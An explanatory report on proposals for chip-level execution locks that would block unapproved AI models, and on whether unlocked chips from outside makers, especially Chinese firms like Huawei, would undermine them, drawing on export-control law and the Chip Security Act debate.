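# Chipmakers outside a licensing regime and the limits of hardware locks on AI models

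## What an execution lock is and which chipmakers would have to adopt it

An execution lock is a mechanism in a computer chip, or in the low-level software that controls it, that prevents unapproved artificial intelligence models from running. Proposals for such locks usually focus on Nvidia, the American company whose chips most AI developers use. But if Nvidia's chips blocked unapproved models, people could turn to other companies' chips. Chinese companies such as Huawei and Moore Threads already sell AI chips, and they may never build in a lock that foreign governments want. How much this weakens the idea depends on how many such chips exist, how well they work, who would buy them and whether governments could keep them out. US export law calls the general concern "foreign availability", and tests whether a comparable foreign product makes a control ineffective.

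### Models and the chips that run them

A model such as the one behind ChatGPT consists mostly of a large file of numbers, called parameters or weights. A developer sets these numbers by training, a long calculation over huge amounts of data. Inference is running the trained model to get answers. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models on their own servers and sell access, so they can watch for misuse and close accounts. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it on their own hardware. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* gives as the case for such models that only they can truly belong to their users, and as the case against that nobody can block a criminal from using them.

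Governments have trouble regulating files that anyone can download. In July 2026 the Trump administration reportedly revived a push to ban Chinese AI models after the launch of Kimi K3, a capable open-weight model from China. Uko (2026) pointed out in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* that downloadable weights could make such a ban nearly impossible to enforce. Chips are easier to control because nobody can copy them over the internet, which is the main appeal of an execution lock.

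The chips in question are accelerators and consumer graphics cards. An accelerator is a chip for AI calculation in data centres. Many accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), which descend from the chips that draw images in video games, though some have no graphics function. A consumer graphics card is a GPU for personal computers, and it can also run AI models that fit in its memory. To generate text, a chip must repeatedly read the model's weights from memory, so its memory bandwidth, the number of bytes it can read per second, often limits its speed. The most powerful accelerators therefore use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that few companies can make.

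A lock that covered only accelerators would miss gaming cards. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports that some customers have bought these cards in bulk and linked them together for AI training, in breach of Nvidia's terms of service. Extending the lock to graphics cards would make it a much broader measure, because they are in ordinary people's computers, whereas high-end AI chips for data centres were less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023.

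### Two proposals from 2026

The simplest version of the idea appeared on LessWrong, an online forum about AI and reasoning. *What If We Enforced AI Model Safety At the Level Of GPUs?* proposes that GPUs load a model's tensors, the blocks of numbers that hold its weights, only if the model comes with a certificate showing that it complies with some safety standard. The proposal is meant to address the risk of cyberattacks by AI agents. Developers of closed models monitor how customers use them, but nobody does this for downloaded models.

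The author suggests that a model would need a certificate to get access to scarce GPUs, much as websites use certificates to gain visitors' trust. Certificate authorities such as Let's Encrypt issue these to sites that encrypt their traffic. The analogy fails on incentives, which matter most for chips from other makers. Visitors to a website want the browser to check its certificate because the check protects them, whereas the lock restrains the GPU's owner, who therefore has a reason to prefer a chip without one.

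The author concedes that nobody yet knows how to establish that a model is safe. The chip could instead accept only the version its developer released, since further training can remove a model's safeguards. That would also block harmless changes by researchers and hobbyists, so the rule might apply only to models above some level of dangerous capability.

The author proposes putting the check in CUDA, the closed-source Nvidia software through which AI programs use the company's GPUs. New Nvidia chips tend to work only with recent versions of CUDA, so a check in the next version would reach the hardware best suited to any dangerous future model, while clusters of older GPUs would be slower and more expensive to run. One commenter preferred to put the check in the chip itself, as Apple does with chips that run only software bearing its signature. Either way, the lock would apply only to Nvidia's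 products. The author also doubts that Nvidia would agree, since the company owes its success to demand for its GPUs and a lock would limit what customers can do with them. Even after building a proof of concept on a security feature of AMD's processors, the author thought the biggest open questions were about economic incentives and industry consensus more than technical possibility.

Andre Kramer, who writes on Substack as andrekramermsc, would use a similar mechanism for nearly the opposite purpose, to prevent secret development by companies and governments. Under his "Verified Open weights" scheme, an advanced chip would compute a cryptographic checksum of a model's weights, a short code that changes if any of the weights change. The chip would not run or train the model unless the weights, or later changes to them, were public. Continued training would need the consent of several parties,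 such as a quorum of three. As Kramer states it, the scheme would shut out the closed models that the LessWrong author regards as safer. That author objected in a comment, arguing that a company that monitors its users can catch an attack that the model fails to detect.

The two schemes would create different customers for unlocked chips. Under the certificate rule, anyone with an uncertified model would want one, even a hobbyist with a single graphics card. Kramer's rule would mainly affect organisations that want to train or run large models in private, which are fewer but have far more money. Kramer admitted that enforcing the check on all hardware would be a huge undertaking, and suggested starting with chips that only confirm that the model a user is running is the one its developer published.

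### The licence designs behind them

Both proposals resemble older work on secure chip features that carry out policy directly, which CNAS (2024), the Center for a New American Security in Washington, called on-chip governance mechanisms. The most similar is offline licensing, which Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, proposed in 2024. O'Gara and colleagues describe a licence as a digital message that entitles one particular chip to a fixed amount of work, such as a number of clock cycles. A meter on the chip counts the work, and when the licence runs out, the chip slows down or stops until its owner gets another. The issuing authority signs each licence with a secret key, and the chip checks the signature, so an owner cannot forge a licence. Serial numbers for the licence and the chip prevent the owner from using a licence twice or on another chip. Intel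 has sold a similar commercial system, in which customers pay to unlock features of a processor they already have.

James Petrie has worked out two versions in detail. His *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) puts the check in firmware, the permanent software inside a chip, and estimates that chips with certain common security features could support it within a year. Nvidia's H100 accelerator appears to have those features. Firmware has the weakness that one successful physical attack may defeat it, so Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, scatters thousands of small security circuits across the chip. Each controls some minor but necessary operation, such as routing data left or right. Its allowance is zero when the chip powers on, rises when a valid licence arrives and falls with every operation, and at zero the circuit blocks the operation it controls.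 An attacker would have to disable most of these circuits without damaging the chip. Each needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would take up roughly 0.5% of an H100, which has 80 billion. (Petrie and three co-authors moved the check to a separate processor in a tamper-proof enclosure in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025).)

The off-switch and the RAND licence limit how much a chip computes, regardless of which model it runs. Petrie mentions licences for "specific model weights" only as future work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates the readiness of 20 mechanisms on a four-step scale: currently deployable, near-term, requires R&D, and speculative. It places hardware off-switches and hardware-enforced licensing on the third step, meaning that they are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. It gives its lowest rating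 to cryptographic control of training by several parties, which is close to Kramer's quorum. An execution lock has to do what these designs do and also tell one model from another, so the ratings probably overstate its readiness. A simple check in Nvidia's driver software could be ready much sooner, but a determined owner could remove it more easily.

No such lock on model weights is in force. Ma, Forzani and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, describe hardware enforcement in general as still largely policy proposals. The bill in Congress that sounds most similar is a bipartisan one from July 2026 that would require kill switches, but it applies to AI models that cost $100 million or more to train. James (2026) reported in *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* that the Department of Homeland Security could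 order a model slowed or shut down under the bill. The Chip Security Act concerns where exported chips end up, not the models they run.

### Where in the supply chain a lock could go

Governments that wanted an execution lock would need a licensing regime, with rules and an approving body to decide which models locked chips may run, and would have to enforce those decisions. A chip company that built the lock into its products, by choice or under law, would be a participating maker, and one that sold capable chips without the lock would be an outside maker. Several firms contribute to a chip before a customer switches it on, and they differ considerably in their power to impose or refuse a lock.

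Chip designers such as Nvidia, AMD and Huawei have the most control, because they decide which circuits go into their chips and which signatures the firmware accepts. Petrie acknowledges that his off-switches would need substantial work from the leading accelerator designers. When Chinese authorities investigated alleged backdoors in Nvidia's H20 chip, the company said its GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", in a statement quoted by The National (2025).

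A foundry is a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs, such as TSMC in Taiwan or SMIC in China. It does not normally add circuits of its own, so it could not supply a lock that the designer had left out. A government could, however, forbid it to make powerful chips without a lock, and inspectors could take apart a sample of finished chips to check. They would have few factories to watch. Ansari writes that as of 2023, TSMC dominated the most advanced manufacturing, and Samsung and Intel were the only other companies doing it. All three are in the United States or places friendly to it. SMIC, being in China, would have no reason to enforce an American rule on a Chinese customer. The foundries depend in turn on equipment makers, above all the Dutch company ASML, whose most advanced machines are already under export restrictions.

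Memory makers could also help enforce the lock. Petrie suggests hiding some of the security circuits in the logic layer of an HBM stack, where an attacker would struggle to reach them. He proposes this as physical protection, but it could also impose the lock on chip designers that don't want it. If the few companies that make HBM sold only stacks with the lock inside, those designers would have to accept it or find other memory. Consumer graphics cards generally use a different and more common kind of memory, so this method wouldn't cover them.

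The chip's designer normally writes the driver, the software that lets an operating system use the chip. The driver is the cheapest place for a lock and the quickest to change, as the LessWrong proposal assumes, but it is also the most exposed to tampering. AMD publishes the source code of much of its AI software, so a user could defeat a lock there by deleting the check and rebuilding the program, unless the firmware underneath repeated the check.

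The last group is the sellers: server manufacturers, cloud companies that rent out computing time, and shops. They cannot put a lock into a chip, but they can refuse to stock chips without one, and a government can punish them if they stock them. Export licensing also operates at the point of sale, and two proposals would use it to encourage designers to add security features. A second CNAS report, published in December 2024, would exempt chips with approved security features from any new export restrictions. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* would keep existing controls and extend them only to less secure chips. Both offers would be valuable to a company that exports from the United States, but not to Huawei.

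### Three kinds of outside maker

Chinese firms are the outside makers that most people have in mind. Huawei promotes its 910C accelerator as a genuine competitor to Nvidia's GPUs, according to a letter from the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025) to the US Commerce Secretary. These firms answer to Beijing, which is writing its own controls. A draft from October 2026 would add 23 AI technologies, from model weights to chip designs, to China's export control list (Stan, 2026, *China proposes export controls on its advanced AI models and chip designs*). A Chinese lock under Beijing's rules is therefore conceivable, but one controlled by a foreign approving body is much harder to imagine, given that China reportedly blocked imports of the H20 only because it suspected a backdoor.

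American and allied companies would become outside makers if the scheme were voluntary and they turned it down. Nvidia may well be among them. TweakTown observed that wider use of open-weight models means more inference and so more demand for Nvidia's hardware. *As Washington panics about Chinese AI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, urged Washington in July 2026 to embrace open models such as Kimi. That month Nvidia and 24 other companies signed a letter in support of open weights. *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (James, 2026) lists chipmakers, server vendors and cloud operators among the signatories, so the reluctance to restrict open models extends from chip design to sale. In December, *Jensen Huang's five-page statement sheds light on Nvidia's next steps* (Ahmed, 2026) still described a future for open-weight AI as one of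 Huang's aims, alongside keeping CUDA relevant. None of these companies has been offered this lock, and opposing a ban on models is not quite the same as refusing a lock. Still, a voluntary regime could lose its largest maker at the start. Legislation would solve the problem for companies in the countries that passed it.

A chip-design start-up in a country outside the regime would have no obligations to the approving body, and the lack of a lock might be its best selling point. But it would still need someone to manufacture its chips. If it wanted the most advanced process and HBM, it would have to buy from the same few suppliers as everyone else, so a rule on foundries or memory makers would affect it too. It could instead accept a slower chip made with an older process and ordinary memory, or it could go to SMIC, if SMIC had capacity to spare after serving Huawei and its other Chinese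 customers.

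## The argument that one unlocked supplier defeats the control

The simplest objection to an execution lock is that it fails as soon as one company sells a capable chip without it. Two arguments lead to this conclusion. The static argument is that, in the chip market as it is, a determined user needs only one source of unlocked chips to run a forbidden open-weight model, because anyone can copy its weights. The dynamic argument is that the lock would increase demand for unlocked chips, because buyers would trust locked chips less and some would turn to makers outside the licensing regime.

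### What the static argument assumes

The static argument holds only if the forbidden model's weights are in circulation, some unlocked chip can run them, the user can get that chip, and one person running the model is enough for the rule to have failed.

The weights of an open-weight model are public, and nobody can recall them from everyone who has downloaded them. Companies can keep other models' weights on their own servers, unless someone steals or leaks a copy. But the LessWrong proposal is mainly about downloadable models, and Kramer's scheme would restrain organisations that train models in secret, which would already have the weights.

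The largest models need more than one unlocked chip. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at half a byte each, has 500 gigabytes of weights. A user would need at least seven chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, the amount in a standard Nvidia H100. A company or a well-funded criminal group could afford that, though most individuals could not. Smaller models fit on a single graphics card. Speed is less of an obstacle, since a slow chip gives much the same answers later. A patient user can even run a model on an ordinary processor from a computer's main memory.

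The user also does not have to own the chip. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), points out that export controls have a gap because foreign developers can rent powerful chips from American cloud companies instead of importing them. An execution lock would have the same gap in reverse, because someone in a country that banned unlocked chips could rent them in a country that had not. One cloud company could serve such customers worldwide.

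### Preventing any use and limiting scale

Whether a single use counts as failure depends on the purpose of the rule. Some harms require very little computing. A person who wants instructions for making a biological weapon, for example, may need only a few answers from a model. If the purpose is to prevent any such use, the rule would fail whether outside makers supplied 5% of the world's AI chips or 0.1%.

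Other harms grow with the amount of computing behind them. The LessWrong author was worried about cyberattacks by AI agents, and an attacker who wants to run a hundred thousand agents at once needs a lot of chips. If 5% of chips were unlocked, all forbidden activity would have to fit into that 5% and compete with legitimate customers for the same chips. A rule meant to limit the scale of misuse could therefore succeed even if some people got around it.

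It would not necessarily cut misuse by 95%, however. Say there are 20 million AI chips, of which 1 million are unlocked. If forbidden uses would have occupied 200,000 chips without the lock, there is room for all of them on unlocked hardware, and the lock does no more than raise their costs. If they would have occupied 3 million, at least two-thirds of that activity becomes impossible. The outside makers' share is a ceiling on misuse, and the ceiling matters only for activity large enough to reach it. A lock would therefore do most against very large projects, such as training a leading model in secret, and least against small groups. (The share that counts is the share of computing power. Ten slow chips may do the work of one fast one, so a count of chips could overstate what outside makers contribute.)

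The static argument is thus decisive against a rule that must prevent every use, and much weaker against one that limits scale.

### The foreign availability test

American export law has included a version of the static argument since 1977, when Congress directed the president not to control goods available from other countries unless national security required it, according to the General Accounting Office's report *Export Controls* (1988). The current rules, in Part 768 of the Export Administration Regulations (15 CFR), apply to goods that the United States controls for national security reasons.

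The Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls within the Commerce Department, assesses each claim against four criteria. The definitions below follow its *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria*, and the last column applies them by analogy to an execution lock.

| Criterion | Definition in the regulation | Equivalent for an execution lock |
|---|---|---|
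| Available in fact | The country produces the item or can obtain it from a third country | Users can buy or rent the unlocked chip |
| Non-US source | The supplier is outside US jurisdiction | The maker is outside the licensing regime |
| Sufficient quantity | There is enough of the item to make the control ineffective in achieving its purpose | A handful of chips if the purpose is to prevent any use, a large amount of computing power if it is to limit scale |
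| Comparable quality | The item has the characteristics specified in the control list and is alike in such things as function, technological approach, performance thresholds, maintainability and service life | The chip can run the forbidden model at a useful speed |

The legal test is more demanding than the static argument because it includes a quantity criterion, which a single foreign chip on sale would not normally meet. For "controlled countries", which include China and Russia, the foreign product must be available in large enough quantities to meet the country's military needs, so that American exports would add little to its military potential. Congress also treats the effectiveness of controls as a matter of degree. Under the U.S. Code, unilateral controls on items widely available abroad are "generally" less effective, while controls that several countries apply together are the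 most effective.

The quality criterion is probably too strict for an execution lock because it compares the foreign product with the American one. A Chinese accelerator could be far slower than Nvidia's best, and so fail the comparison, but still run the forbidden model well enough for its user.

A company can start the process by submitting evidence, and an official technical advisory committee or the Commerce Department itself can also start it. A company's claim should lead to a decision within four months of the start of the assessment. If the department finds foreign availability, it removes the national security control or approves the licence in question. However, it can refuse the licence for foreign policy reasons, and the president can keep the control after deciding that national security requires it. The president must then negotiate with the governments of the supplying countries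 to end the foreign supply. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Availability Procedures* (2020) describes this as putting foreign competitors under the same constraints as American exporters. So the law lets the government keep a control even after finding that foreign goods undermine it.

The test concerns exports, so it would not formally govern an execution lock that also applied to chips sold within the United States. It is useful here as a worked-out standard for deciding when a foreign product defeats a control.

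GAO (1987) told Congress that few American firms had asked for a determination of foreign availability. By July 1987 the Commerce Department had begun 35 assessments and finished nine, which took 16 months on average instead of the intended 90 days. Only two of the nine led to the removal of controls, on automatic wafer saws and a type of infrared detector. In three others the department decided that its existing rules already required no licence, and in the remaining four it found no foreign availability. GAO blamed the delays partly on the department's reluctance to publish a finding that the Defense Department opposed. Commerce officials said that Defense often disputed findings that supported removing a control but had never disputed one that supported keeping it. Commerce found foreign availability in a few more cases later in 1987.

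The next well-documented case came in 2014 and concerned plasma etching machines, which cut fine patterns into silicon wafers during chipmaking. Electronic Design's *SEMI wins semiconductor etch equipment export control ruling* (2015) describes the assessment as the first of its kind in more than 20 years. SEMI, an association of equipment makers, claimed that China already made comparable machines. AMEC, a Chinese manufacturer, helped SEMI support this claim, and officials visited a Chinese producer and a foundry that used a Chinese machine. In the Federal Register (2015), the Commerce Department announced that China had enough machines of comparable quality to make the control ineffective. It asked the State Department to propose removing the machines from the control list of the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 41 countries then coordinated their export controls. In May 2015 the Commerce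 Department also made the machines eligible for a licence exception, as recorded in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2014 Plenary Agreements Implementation and Country Policy Amendments* (2015).

That is the only assessment listed in the programme guidance on the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Office of Technology Evaluation* page. In 2020 the Bureau referred to the "small number of claims received". The procedure is still in force. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), the Bureau sought to extend the paperwork for it, using a planning estimate of two respondents rather than a count of actual claims.

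Successful claims may be rare because companies find it easier to lobby for a rule change than to prove a case, so their rarity is poor evidence that foreign goods rarely undermine controls. The etching decision shows what kind of proof officials found persuasive. They went to see whether Chinese factories were making and using the machines, which is a higher standard than finding a rival product in a catalogue.

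### What the dynamic argument adds

The static argument is enough to show that a rule fails if it has to prevent every use. The dynamic argument matters for rules that limit scale, because those rules depend on the outside makers' share staying small.

A small outside share can grow quickly in relative terms. In the 5% example, if customers who buy one in twenty of the participating makers' chips switch to unlocked ones, the outside share rises from 5% to 9.75%. The ceiling on misuse nearly doubles, even though the participating makers keep 95% of their sales. This can happen only if enough buyers dislike the lock so much that they accept whatever they lose by switching, and if outside makers can supply them.

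Buyers with no interest in forbidden models might still have reasons to avoid a lock. The approving body could change its rules after they had paid for the chips, or a fault could stop a legitimate model from running. A foreign government might also fear that Washington would use the lock as leverage in an unrelated dispute. CSIS argues similarly that much milder security features could create openings for suppliers that seem more neutral. It expects companies in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Israel to benefit even if their technology is no better. Its precedents include the Clipper chip, a 1990s American plan for encryption that the government could unlock, and China's complaint about Nvidia's H20.

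The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), which represents American chip companies, told the Commerce Department in 2025 that export restrictions had caused many customers to switch to non-US suppliers, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Commerce Dept. Should Revisit Chip Controls, Industry Group Says* (2025). SIA's members would gain from looser controls, so its account should be treated with some caution. Export restrictions also differ from hardware locks, because a customer who cannot legally buy an Nvidia chip has to look elsewhere, while one who can buy a locked Nvidia chip may decide that it is still the best available.

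Limited supply could also slow the process. If outside makers are already selling everything they can produce, extra demand will at first raise their prices more than their output. Growth would then depend on new factories, which take years to build, and on governments willing to pay for them. CSIS says Beijing has used earlier export controls to justify large investments in Chinese chip companies such as Biren and Moore Threads, though it might have made many of those investments anyway. The neutral suppliers in Europe and Israel would escape a purely American rule but not one that their own governments had joined.

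### The dispute over the Chip Security Act

No government has imposed an execution lock, so nobody has observed how buyers react to one. The closest case is the dispute over the Chip Security Act, a US bill to stop the smuggling of AI chips to China. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and eight representatives from both parties introduced a House version, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025).

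The original Chip Security Act would have required location verification within 180 days for exported high-performance AI chips. According to CSIS, it left out consumer hardware. It also called for a study of further mechanisms, including ways to throttle a chip, which the government could have required within two years. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version in March 2026. The new text, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a mechanism for checking whether an exported chip has gone somewhere illegal. The mechanism can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and periodic audits at the customer's site would qualify.

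Under the strictest option, the chip would answer signals from servers at known locations. A message cannot travel faster than light, so a quick reply shows that the chip is close to the server. This would help the authorities locate a chip, but the chip would still run any model its owner chose.

Under a clause quoted in the Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act*, the bill is also not to be read as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would disable a chip outside an approved area. The Center, an American non-profit that supports the bill, says that the bill "explicitly forbids" such features, but the quoted clause does not ban companies from adding them voluntarily. Either way, the Act would be a poor legal basis for an execution lock, which hinders a chip's functionality by design.

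The bill has wide support in Congress, and the House committee approved it by 42 votes to 0, but it was not law as of early December 2026. In July, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported a move to add three export control measures aimed at China to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which nearly always passes. In mid-November the Chip Security Act was one of three chip-security bills being considered for the Senate version, and Rehman expected the final text of the defence bill in December. The chairman of the Senate Banking Committee then endorsed adding a slate of bills on chip sales to China, probably including this one, to the defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

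Nvidia says publicly, as it did over the H20, that its chips should have no backdoors or kill switches. That is a better argument against an execution lock than against a location check. In 2025 its chief executive also disputed the need for the bill, saying there was "no evidence" that anyone was smuggling the company's chips to China, according to The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track*. The company may be less opposed in private. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had told him they could implement the bill's tracking measures. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that they put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

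SIA, whose members include Nvidia, publicly opposed the bill in March 2026. It called the proposed mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" and warned that hasty legislation could undermine global trust in American chips (SIA, 2026). SIA, CCIA and other industry groups asked Congress to evaluate the technology with NIST, the government's standards agency, before passing any mandate. If Foster's account is accurate, the claim of infeasibility is weak, at least for Nvidia. The warning about trust could still hold, because even a feature that works perfectly can deter buyers.

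CSIS objects to mandatory location verification on practical and commercial grounds. It reports critics' concern that smugglers could fake a chip's location, and notes that many data centres have little or no connection to the internet. Cost is a smaller problem, since CSIS estimates the firmware update at under $1 million and a worldwide network of servers at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. It sees the main danger as customers coming to regard American chips as instruments of American regulation, and would prefer voluntary verification. DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* likewise argues that companies may have good commercial reasons to verify location, but that a government mandate would give the impression of growing US control over the technology. On that view, compulsion does more damage than the feature itself, and an execution lock required by a government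 would face the same problem.

The bill's supporters think it would help American sales. The Center for AI Safety argues that without location checks, officials must either restrict exports broadly, which drives buyers to Chinese chips, or allow more exports and accept more smuggling. With checks, it says, they could safely approve more sales. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* makes much the same case and adds that companies could choose their own method, possibly including on-site inspections. Some companies agree. *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*, from June 2026, describes a letter in which they rejected the claim that the bill would hurt American sales abroad. Supporters also say the bill would make it easier to sell to countries such as Malaysia and Indonesia.

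Both sides are making predictions that sales figures cannot test while the bill is not in force. The dispute still bears on an execution lock, because the bill would restrict buyers much less than a lock would. It covers exported data-centre chips and leaves their owners free to run any model. If the bill makes some customers look for other suppliers, a chip that cannot run certain models should put off more.

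The supporters' reply is also harder to apply to locked chips. A location check can replace a stricter rule, so a buyer in Malaysia may accept one to get a chip that Washington would otherwise refuse to export. Most buyers of a locked chip would get nothing comparable, since they can already buy the same chip without the lock. Governments could offer some foreign customers export permission in exchange for accepting the lock, as the proposals for conditional export controls would do for other security features, but they would have no equivalent offer for customers at home.

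## The argument that the control holds while outside chips lag

A lock meant to limit the scale of misuse can still work if some chips are unlocked, as long as those chips stay few and weak compared with the locked ones. Several analysts of export controls think Chinese chips will stay that way for years. They say Chinese chipmakers trail Nvidia, have limited supply, and depend on equipment, memory and factories that the United States and its allies influence. By this argument, an execution lock would make forbidden activity slower and more expensive even if it never stopped it, and that can be enough to justify the lock.

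### The case for an incomplete control

The most detailed account of the lag, McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit* (December 2025), defends export controls and argues that Huawei is falling further behind Nvidia. McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, attributes this mainly to manufacturing. Controls on equipment have kept SMIC, Huawei's foundry, at "7 nanometres", a generation of chipmaking that Nvidia last used for an AI chip in 2020. Huawei cannot make up the difference with volume either. McGuire estimates that even if it increased its output a hundredfold by 2027, it would produce less than half as much computing power a year as Nvidia.

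That forecast relied on Huawei's published plans, which have since changed. Ma (2026), in *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread*, reports in the state-run Global Times that Huawei expects to launch its Ascend 960DT accelerator in early 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule. The change is a reason not to rely too heavily on company roadmaps, though an earlier launch doesn't show that SMIC can make the chip in large numbers.

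CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) argues that the supply chain for the most advanced AI chips lies within a few allied countries, so only those countries would have to coordinate to get a hardware mechanism into every such chip. The report singles out Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan for American diplomacy.

The argument does not require the control to be complete. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, from early 2025, says that export controls can at best slow and disrupt Chinese efforts, but still supports keeping them. Ansari similarly argues that a lock need not be unbreakable if breaking it costs companies and criminal groups more than complying. The same standard could apply to buying an unlocked chip, since the buyer is still worse off if that chip is slower, arrives later or needs more electricity for the same work.

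How long a delay would last depends partly on how quickly the computing power needed for a given AI task falls. CSIS quotes an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that better algorithms and model designs improve AI performance about threefold a year. Suppose a group restricted to unlocked chips has a fiftieth of the computing power its plan requires. If that requirement falls by two-thirds each year, the group can carry out the plan after about three and a half years, because 3 to the power of 3.6 is roughly 50. Defenders could use that time to repair vulnerable software.

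But by the same calculation, a given forbidden capability would still come within reach of outside chips even if they stayed fifty times weaker than Nvidia's indefinitely. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) recognises this problem in export controls, which must steadily widen in scope to keep the same capabilities out of reach.

### What Chinese chipmakers still need from abroad

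The best-known dependence is on lithography, the printing of circuit patterns onto silicon wafers with light. Lee (2026), in *Can China’s chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?*, explains the two main methods. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light at wavelengths such as 193 nanometres, and the immersion version puts purified water between the lens and the wafer to print finer patterns. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5-nanometre light, which can print more difficult patterns in fewer steps. Only ASML makes EUV machines, and export restrictions keep them out of China, so SMIC has to print its finest patterns with several rounds of DUV. Each extra round adds a chance of misalignment or defects, which lower the yield, the share of chips that work.

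*China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) reported in July that China had begun producing its own immersion DUV machines. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) puts China's output at five machines a year, against ASML's 130, and says that China's EUV prototype has not yet made any chips. The effort also still relies on Europe. According to *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026), the flagship Chinese machine uses lenses that the German company Zeiss sells only to ASML.

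The second dependence is on foundry capacity, which takes more than lithography. In late 2024 industry sources told CSIS that SMIC had enough DUV machines and that its 7-nanometre output was limited by a shortage of American tools for etching, depositing materials and inspecting wafers. A wafer holds about 80 of the dies, or pieces of silicon, that go into Huawei's Ascend 910B, and only about 16 of them were fully functional. That is a yield of 20%, compared with roughly 41.5% for Nvidia's GPUs when they moved to TSMC's 7-nanometre process in 2020. (The Financial Times reported a yield of 40% for SMIC in February 2025, which CSIS's sources disputed.)

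SMIC then eased the shortage by obtaining tools from other Chinese companies. Two of them, SiEn and Pensun, had bought American equipment on the understanding that they would use it for less advanced chips, and had left some of it idle. CSIS expected the added tools to allow a large increase in production. James reports that China's own toolmakers are also much stronger in etching and deposition than in lithography. American leverage over etching and deposition will therefore probably weaken first.

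An accelerator also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The United States banned sales of advanced HBM to China in December 2024, but the plan had leaked in August. CSIS heard that Huawei had stockpiled at least a year's supply, mostly from Samsung. Even so, the research firm SemiAnalysis, cited by McGuire, estimated that Huawei could make up to 1.5 million AI dies in 2025 but finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips for lack of HBM.

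This shortage may ease before China has EUV. In August 2026 The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that CXMT, the country's leading memory maker, had begun making small quantities of HBM3E, the type of memory in Nvidia's H200. By October CXMT was planning to start regular production with yields of only 20% to 30%, according to *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market* (Hess, 2026). Companies normally wait for better yields, so the decision suggests that Chinese chip designers badly need the memory. In late November *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) found that no Chinese maker was yet producing HBM in volume, although Huawei was shipping its own without naming the source.

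Designers also need specialised software to lay out and check a chip with billions of transistors, and American companies lead in making it. This is probably the weakest of these dependencies for an established company like Huawei, because software it has already installed can keep working after sales stop. A ban would do more harm to a start-up that has to buy everything new.

### Writing the lock into foundry rules

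American law can apply to a chip that has never been in the United States. Under the foreign direct product rule, the government can require a licence for a foreign-made item if its maker used certain American technology or software, or a plant that relies on equipment derived from them. If an Israeli company designs an accelerator and TSMC makes it in Taiwan with American etching machines for a buyer in a third country, the machines are enough to bring the chip under American jurisdiction. Shipping it without a licence exposes the companies involved to American penalties if the rule covers that kind of chip and that buyer. In 2020 the first Trump administration used this power to cut Huawei off from TSMC.

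Washington enforces its claims over goods from abroad. In February 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security announced that the American equipment maker Applied Materials and its South Korean subsidiary would pay about $252 million over illegal exports to China. Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC* (2026) reports 56 shipments worth about $126 million and says the penalty was the legal maximum. According to Dibble and McBride's *Export Enforcement Update* (2026), the bureau did not accept that work done on the tools abroad had made them non-American. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC received the equipment before anyone paid a fine.

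The "Foundry Rule" of January 2025 comes closest to what an execution lock would need. As CSIS describes it, the rule puts advanced chip production on a white list, which should prevent unapproved Chinese AI firms from getting powerful chips made at TSMC. A government could add a condition that designers on the list build the lock into their accelerators. This would considerably extend the existing controls, which cover who receives a chip and how powerful it is, by also limiting what approved customers could do with it. It might well require new legislation. Enforcement would be far easier if Taiwan and South Korea agreed, because their governments could then inspect the factories under their own laws.

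Such a requirement would address much of the concern about neutral suppliers in France or Israel, which need the same foundries as Nvidia for their most advanced chips. In practice, it would not bind SMIC's customers. They legally fall under American jurisdiction, and CSIS says SMIC's production of 7-nanometre chips with American equipment is already illegal, but the United States has no practical way to stop a Chinese factory from using machines it already has.

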